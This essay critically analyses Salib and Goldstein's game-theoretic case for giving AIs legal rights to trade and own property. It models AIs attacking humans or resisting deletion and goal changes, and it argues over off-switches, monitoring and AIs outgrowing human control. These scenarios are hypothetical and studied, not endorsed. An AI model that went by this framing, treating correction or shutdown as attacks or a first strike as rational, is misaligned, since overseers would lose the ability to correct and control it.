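Attacking is no longer the best response to a player who trades. Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade has this effect. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Neither case involved a side whose abilities were growing as fast as an AI's might.

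The total of 1,667 trades assumes that the relationship will not end early. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future payoffs would generally just increase the number required. That holds only if the continuation probability, δ, is above 0.9994, because trading is worth 3/(1 − δ) on average, and this must exceed 5,000. At lower values of δ, no number of trades is enough. The relationship would have to last about four and a half years on average with one trade a day, or about two days with a thousand. The number of trades therefore matters less than whether all future trade is worth more than a successful attack.

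Past trade doesn't deter an attack, although Salib and Goldstein's model makes it appear to. In their worked example, the players can trade up to three times, earning 4 each per trade, or either can end the game by attacking for 10. Trading all three times earns each player 12, so Salib and Goldstein find that peace lasts to the final round. But they assume that an attacker's total is 10 whenever it attacks, as if it lost everything it had earned from trading. People who had bought a vaccine formula would still have it after deleting the AI that designed it. If an attacker in the final round kept the 8 it had earned from the first two trades, it would finish with 18 instead of 12. Peace therefore requires that the players not know of any trade that it will be the last, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge elsewhere in the article.

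### Why a right not to be harmed would do little

A simpler proposal is to forbid people from deleting AIs or changing their goals without good reason. Owners could still decide what the AIs worked on. Salib and Goldstein suppose that an AI would then get 1,500 by obeying and its human owners would get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from war, and the humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone, so neither side attacks.

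This peace depends on the exact payoffs. The AI must get more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. In the original table, the amount to divide was 5,000, the payoff for attacking a side that holds back. If that payoff were 3,999, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division would satisfy both sides.

An AI would also have reason to doubt that the right would last. Any improvement in its treatment comes at its owners' expense, so they would gain by repealing or ignoring the right. Trade, by contrast, gives people a reason to keep their word, because they would lose future vaccines by breaking it.

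### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Salib and Goldstein accept that the game without rights could be a stag hunt or chicken. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because theorists have often used it to model conflict without law and because it is the hardest of these games to escape. Their numbers are only illustrative. If the AIs needed people to run power stations, and people needed AIs to run hospitals and banks, a successful attack might be worth only 2,500 to either side. Each side's best response to the other holding back would then be to hold back too, even without new rights.

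In *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a podcast interview about the article, Filan (2025) suggested that there is no dilemma if one side knows it can win. Salib agreed, as long as the winner would not suffer too much harm. The argument therefore applies to a range of cases between an AI that people can safely switch off and one that can safely ignore them. Nobody has measured how wide that range is.

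The remedy itself leads to a stag hunt, as Salib and Goldstein point out. If one side is going to attack, the other gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by trading, so mutual attack is still an equilibrium. They also write that cooperation becomes the dominant strategy once AIs have these rights, but it isn't dominant in the technical sense. Each side needs some confidence that the other won't attack, and the amount depends on what trade is worth:

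| Value of trade to each side | Trades needed | Lowest chance of peace at which trading is better |
|---|---|---|
| 5,001 | 1,667 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 3,334 | 17% |
| 50,000 | 16,667 | 2% |

When trade is worth barely more than an attack, then, even a slight suspicion is enough to start a war. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to be worth far more than that. They also suggest granting AIs rights early, while people could still safely force them to work for nothing. Giving up that profit would signal that people meant to cooperate, and a larger profit would make the signal stronger. But an AI might still wonder what people would do once the rights became expensive to honour.

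### One player or many

There could eventually be many powerful AIs. Salib and Goldstein argue that copies of one AI would act as a single player if they had identical goals and could coordinate, and that the first powerful AI might discourage investment in others. But copies with different instructions may behave differently, and several companies are trying to build the first powerful AI.

Having several AIs could make peace easier or harder. An AI that profited from trade would have a reason to warn people if another AI planned an attack. But a single hostile AI could start a war that all the others wanted to avoid. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs own their numerical weights and the computing resources they need to exist. It argues that even a superintelligent AI would have reasons to keep a bargain with humans, one being that the bargain would protect AIs from each other.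 The need for such protection gives AIs a reason to want laws and courts, but they might prefer to set up their own and leave people out.

Humanity is not one player either. In the model, the law unites people behind the owner of an AI, whose interests may differ from everyone else's. Suppose deleting an AI would bring its owner a gain of 10 but create a risk of war, with an average loss to humanity of 100, of which the owner bears 1. The owner would delete the AI even though humanity as a single player would not. Salib gave Filan a similar explanation for some wars between countries, in which a leader gains from a war that harms the country as a whole.

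The owners would also lose the most from AI rights. Filan asked why a company would spend money building an AI that could then leave and work for itself. Salib replied that companies might stop building such AIs or move to another country. The law could instead require an AI to pay its maker perhaps 15% or 20% of its revenue until investors had received a set return. This tax would reduce the gains from trade while it lasted, and could make war more likely if those gains were already small.

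*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats legal personhood for AIs as a way to settle conflicts between humans. It predicts, for instance, that people who become attached to AIs will want to protect them, which will lead to disputes with other people. A model with a single human player can't represent these disputes, though they may decide whether AIs receive rights and for how long.

### Promises that an AI could believe

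Salib recalled in the interview that in 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would store GPT-4 on a hard drive for future historians. Altman made this announcement to the public, and GPT-4 would have no legal claim against OpenAI if the company later erased the drive.

Filan asked whether reputation could replace law, since a company that cheats its customers soon loses them. Salib thought reputation could support some trade, mostly in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, but would be a weak basis for a large economy in which any money an AI earned legally belonged to its owner.

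Legal rights solve only part of this problem, because people also control the legislatures that could repeal them. Salib and Goldstein reassure readers that people would probably unite to override AIs' rights if AIs did something frightening. An AI could draw the same conclusion and trust its rights less. It would then have to rely on people continuing to gain more from trade than from attacking it.

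Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Fighting is worth an average of 40% of the total to each side, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%. Peaceful division becomes harder if one side is growing stronger.

Now suppose both sides expect the AIs' chance of winning to rise to 90% within ten years. War would then be worth 72% to the AIs, so people could get at most 28% in any peaceful division. Ignoring what they would earn in the meantime, people would do better to fight now, which would give them 40% on average. Knowing this, the AIs would have a reason to attack first.

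Trade can remove this reason to fight if it makes the total grow enough. For 28% of the future total to match 40% of today's, the total must grow by 43%. If the AIs left people only the 8% people could expect from a war, the total would have to grow fivefold. Salib and Goldstein say that rights to trade avoid the problem of shifting power, but this is true only if people expect that much growth and a share of it.

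Filan raised the same worry, adding that trade could make the AIs better at war. He recalled that John von Neumann had wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union at once because he thought waiting gained nothing. Salib replied that Filan should be "medium worried". He pointed out that the United States could easily seize Guatemala's resources but buys its coffee instead. A war would harm even a side that was sure to win, although the United States also has diplomatic and domestic reasons not to invade its neighbours.

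#### Whether people would have anything to sell

The argument also requires that AIs still gain from trade with people once AIs are better at every task. Salib and Goldstein rely on *comparative advantage*, the principle that it can pay to hire someone less capable if your time is worth more elsewhere. Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice saves $200 by hiring Betty, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500.

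Similarly, an AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might hire people to maintain its computers, so that it could use every chip to search for primes. This works if the AI is short of chips, since people don't need them to live. But if it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and it would do better to take over the power supply and do the maintenance itself.

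Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Alice will pay Betty up to $500, but if many accountants compete for the work, the price could fall below what Betty needs to live on. Filan raised this possibility, and added that explaining a task to a person might take an AI more effort than doing it. Salib agreed that both could happen. He thought peace was possible only if neither side could foresee an early end to profitable trade, so the proposal depends on an economic forecast that nobody can yet make with confidence.

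### Whether property would make AIs more dangerous

One objection to giving AIs rights is that an AI with money could buy more computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would make little difference to the danger from most AIs, because people could still control a low-power AI that had some money, and a high-power AI would win with or without rights. They argue that a moderately powerful AI would almost certainly go to war if it had no rights, so at worst rights would delay the war.

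They accept that a delay could be harmful. The AI might use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer feared people or gained from trading with them. It would then attack when people had no chance of winning, though they might have won an earlier war.

The payoffs that Salib and Goldstein chose make war almost certain without rights, and the claim that rights would reduce the overall danger depends on this. Suppose people would have a 50% chance of losing an early war, and rights would prevent that war but leave a 30% chance that the AI later became unbeatable and attacked. Granting rights would then reduce the chance of defeat from 50% to 30% if war were otherwise certain, but raise it from 20% to 30% if war were otherwise only 40% likely. Anyone who thinks the original game is a stag hunt, in which the two sides might well keep the peace anyway, therefore has less reason to grant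 rights.

To limit that risk, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs would have to report how they used computing power and could not buy weapons or improve their own abilities without human oversight. Courts could enforce these duties with fines, because the AIs would have property to lose. Fines would have to reflect how much power an AI stood to gain from a violation, since the violation might not yet have harmed anyone.

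Fines deter only violations that someone detects, and close monitoring could itself threaten the peace. Salib told Filan that monitoring could help enforce the law as long as AIs still gained from taking part in the economy. But he considered it an attack, in the model's sense, to control an AI so that it did only what its owner wanted.

People could also make attacking less rewarding for an AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off-switch that works only some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. With the original payoffs, an AI that attacked people who were holding back would get 5,000 if the switch failed and nothing if it worked. If the switch worked more than 40% of the time, the AI would average less than the 3,000 it would get by holding back too.

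The same switch would make it easier for people to attack the AI, so the AI would also need to believe that people would use it only in response to a real danger. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that existing law would let people shut down an AI that had rights if they followed due process. An AI without rights, which people could delete whenever they liked, would have less reason to cooperate with them, though deleting it might involve less paperwork.
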